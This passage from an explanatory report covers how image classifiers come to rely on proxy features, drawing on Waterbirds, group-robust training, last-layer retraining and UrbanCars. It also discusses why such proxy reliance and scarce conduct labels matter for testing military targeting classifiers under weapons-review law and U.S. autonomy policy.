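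*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing all types of explanation when the proxy is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective.

When a classifier predicts legal status, even an accurate map shows only where the evidence it used is located. If the map highlights a man's chest, the classifier may be responding to his jacket, the strap of his bag or the way he is standing. Someone still has to work out which feature affected the answer. Changing the jacket would test one of these possibilities directly.

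### Waterbirds and training for the worst group

Once developers know that a classifier relies on a proxy, they can try to train it differently. The standard experiment comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either an ocean or lake, or a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures:

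| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the test set, each type appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough pictures of birds on the mismatched background to measure accuracy for all four combinations of bird type and background.

An ordinary network averaged 97.3%, weighted by how common each group was in training, but scored only 60% on its worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, and 56 pictures contribute little to an average over 4,795. The researchers instead minimised the penalty for whichever group had the highest:

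$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings, $g$ for a group and $n_g$ for the number of training pictures in it. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight. It raises the weight of groups on which the network does badly, so that their pictures have more effect on the next changes to the settings.

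This objective alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but brought no improvement in a similar experiment with photographs of celebrities. The networks had classified essentially every training picture correctly, including those in the smallest group, so there was little penalty left to reduce in any group. They could do this by memorising the unusual pictures without learning anything that helped with new ones.

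The researchers therefore added a strong penalty for large internal settings to make memorisation harder. With this penalty, the group-based objective reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. They then gave extra priority to small groups, where good training results are least likely to carry over to new pictures. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

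For a targeting classifier, the four groups would be the combinations of dress and conduct in the 1,000-person test. An army might well accept a small loss in average accuracy to avoid flagging most bystanders in military dress. But each training example must be labeled for both dress and conduct so that it can be assigned to a group.

Imperfect groups can still help repair a classifier. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the proxy was whether a person was male or female. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with the correct groups. When the researchers replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes when defining the groups, it was 78.9%. However, they knew the correct hair colours throughout.

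### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks misled by backgrounds had often learned to recognise the birds as well. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. The network scored 38.4% on its worst group in ordinary test pictures because it gave the backgrounds too much weight, but 94% once the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

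An image classifier usually has many layers that turn pixels into features, and a final layer that weighs those features to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the final one with a new layer trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method performed as well as the best methods that retrain the whole network, and took much less computation.

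The repair only works if the earlier layers have learned the relevant feature. One experiment combined handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise, with small photographs of cars and trucks, which are harder. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the researchers could not accurately recover the vehicle type from the network's features. The Waterbirds networks also had an advantage because they had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds.

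A network trained on ordinary photographs may well have features for jackets and rifles, but it is much less likely to have one that distinguishes burying a bomb from repairing a pipe. If that feature is missing, reweighting cannot create it.

### UrbanCars and the problem of a second proxy

Waterbirds has one planted proxy, but surveillance data may have many. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. A network must classify a car as an "urban" type, such as a hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck. Each picture shows the car against a city or country background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of pictures.

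The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks lost when one or both cues were misleading, compared with their accuracy on the usual mix of pictures. The second column lists the cues the training program had labels for.

| Training method | Labelled cue | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
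| Group-based objective | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-based objective | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-based objective | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer retrained | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last layer retrained | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Suppressing one cue made the network rely more on the other. With labels for backgrounds only, the group-based objective greatly reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the harm from misleading objects. With labels for both, it reduced both harms, although accuracy on the usual mix fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. The network trained with both sets of labels was right about 75% of the time when both cues were misleading, compared with 28% after ordinary training.

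Some methods try to avoid using labels by training a network briefly and assuming that whatever it learns first is the shortcut. This did not solve the problem either, because the networks learned the background mainly in their first pass through the data and relied more on the object in the second. Stopping early therefore revealed one cue or the other, but not both.

Li and colleagues' own method did better, losing at most 5.9 points of accuracy even when both cues were misleading. It trains several final layers, each on pictures in which the developers have altered one kind of cue, and combines their outputs according to the kind of alteration a new picture seems to have. The method needs no label for each picture, but developers still have to know which cues to alter.

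A developer who stopped a targeting classifier from relying on dress would also have to test whether it relies on location. This takes more data because there are eight groups to compare, one for each combination of legal status, dress and location. If half the population were bystanders, and dress and location were each misleading for 5% of people, independently, then bystanders for whom both were misleading would make up 0.125% of the population. Finding 300 of them by random sampling would take about 240,000 people.

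### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on reducing the need for labels. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used language models to help train image classifiers. One method trains a network to give similar features to classes with similar written descriptions. Another passes the visual features through part of a language model. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network correctly classified 12.5% of the waterbirds on land. The two methods raised this to 18.2% and 20.2%, but the networks still misclassified about four in five of these birds. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose ordinary network scored far higher.

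Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, automate part of the checking of explanation maps. A human expert describes in words how to recognise each class. A vision-language model then flags regions that influenced a smaller classifier but seem irrelevant, such as a hospital tag beside a knee. Further training penalises the classifier for responding to those regions. The researchers report that this reduced reliance on proxies in both artificial and real datasets.

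They also criticise methods that only balance accuracy between groups, because these aim for equal performance regardless of which features produce it. Their alternative depends on explanation maps, so it could share the maps' weakness with proxies that are spread across the image, such as blur. It also needs a description of what the correct class looks like. An expert can describe a diseased knee, but for many forms of direct participation in hostilities, describing what a single picture shows would not be enough.

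Repairs are therefore most reliable when developers know the proxies and have accurate labels for the groups. The birds, cars and X-rays in these studies have labels that people can check. No comparable public dataset appears to exist for people's legal status.

### Why conduct labels are the bottleneck

To measure accuracy for bystanders in military dress, testers first have to identify those bystanders correctly. The group is small, so mislabeling even a few participants as bystanders can distort the result. In the 1,000-person test, suppose analysts mislabel 2% of the 475 participants in military dress, about ten people, as bystanders. The group recorded as bystanders in military dress then has 35 members, ten of whom are participants. A classifier that judged all 35 correctly would be scored as right on only 25, or 71%.

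The same mistakes would also damage a repair. If a training set had this mix, the group-based objective would give extra weight to a small group in which 29% of the labels were wrong. This would push the classifier to treat some real participants as bystanders, and the developers might think it was relying less on dress.

Strikes seldom provide better labels. The people who could explain what they were doing may be dead, and the attack may have destroyed the physical evidence. In the Barisha case, reviewers with access to military records could not determine what had exploded in the van. If an army counts the dead as fighters by default, the classifier's mistakes will not appear in its records. Strikes also provide no information about people the classifier did not flag, so they cannot show how many participants it missed.

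Captures can provide better evidence, since investigators can question people and examine what they were carrying. But soldiers usually detain people they already suspect, and if that suspicion is based on dress or location, the sample will contain few of the unusual cases needed to test the classifier.

Developers could run an exercise with actors, assigning each person a role, swapping their clothes and filming 300 people in each group. They would know who was planting a dummy bomb. The exercise could show whether dress changes the classifier's answers, but it would not give a trustworthy error rate for a war, because the actors would follow the developers' idea of how participants and bystanders behave.

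Testers can use paired images without knowing what a person was really doing. If adding a jacket changes the answer from "civilian" to "fighter", the classifier relies on the jacket, whichever answer was correct. An army could run this test on ordinary surveillance footage before using a system. But a classifier that passed might still rely on another proxy, and the test would not measure how often its answers were right.

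### What weapons reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a testing method or mention proxy features. But a state could hardly judge whether a weapon that selects people can comply with the principle of distinction without knowing how it treats civilians who resemble fighters.

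It is less clear whether the duty covers a classifier that recommends targets but does not control a weapon. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) examines this question and the legal implications of proxy data. Afina also sees a need to review machine-learning systems repeatedly. A single review before deployment would not cover a classifier that its developers later retrained on data from a new district.

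The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). One section covers verification, validation, testing and evaluation. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive* adds that senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies.

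The directive does not specifically mention testing for reliance on proxy features, and its closest provisions concern failures more generally. An article by the Federation of American Scientists on the directive's original version quotes a list of causes of failure that includes decoys, other enemy countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Such failures can lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not intend to target.

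That definition fits some proxy errors better than others. If an operator sets a weapon to attack fighters and it attacks a farmer in a camouflage jacket, the engagement is clearly unintended. But if a classifier labels the farmer a fighter and an officer then approves an attack on that man, the weapon hits the person the officer chose. A test that only compared the person struck with the person selected would count this as a success.

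The policy may also have changed recently. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within about 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a new text.

Congress has considered similar legal requirements. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would set rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes committee text that would write the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected "in realistic operational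 environments against adaptive adversaries". The same year's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds.

A strict tester could take "realistic" to require bystanders in military dress and fighters in civilian clothes. But the standard sets no minimum number of people for any group, and a system could meet an overall accuracy target while misclassifying most people in the smallest groups. A more specific rule could require developers to report the number of cases and errors in each group, and how often changing a person's dress or location changes the classification.

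The committee text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help testers find groups they had overlooked, but only if someone discovers the errors affecting them.
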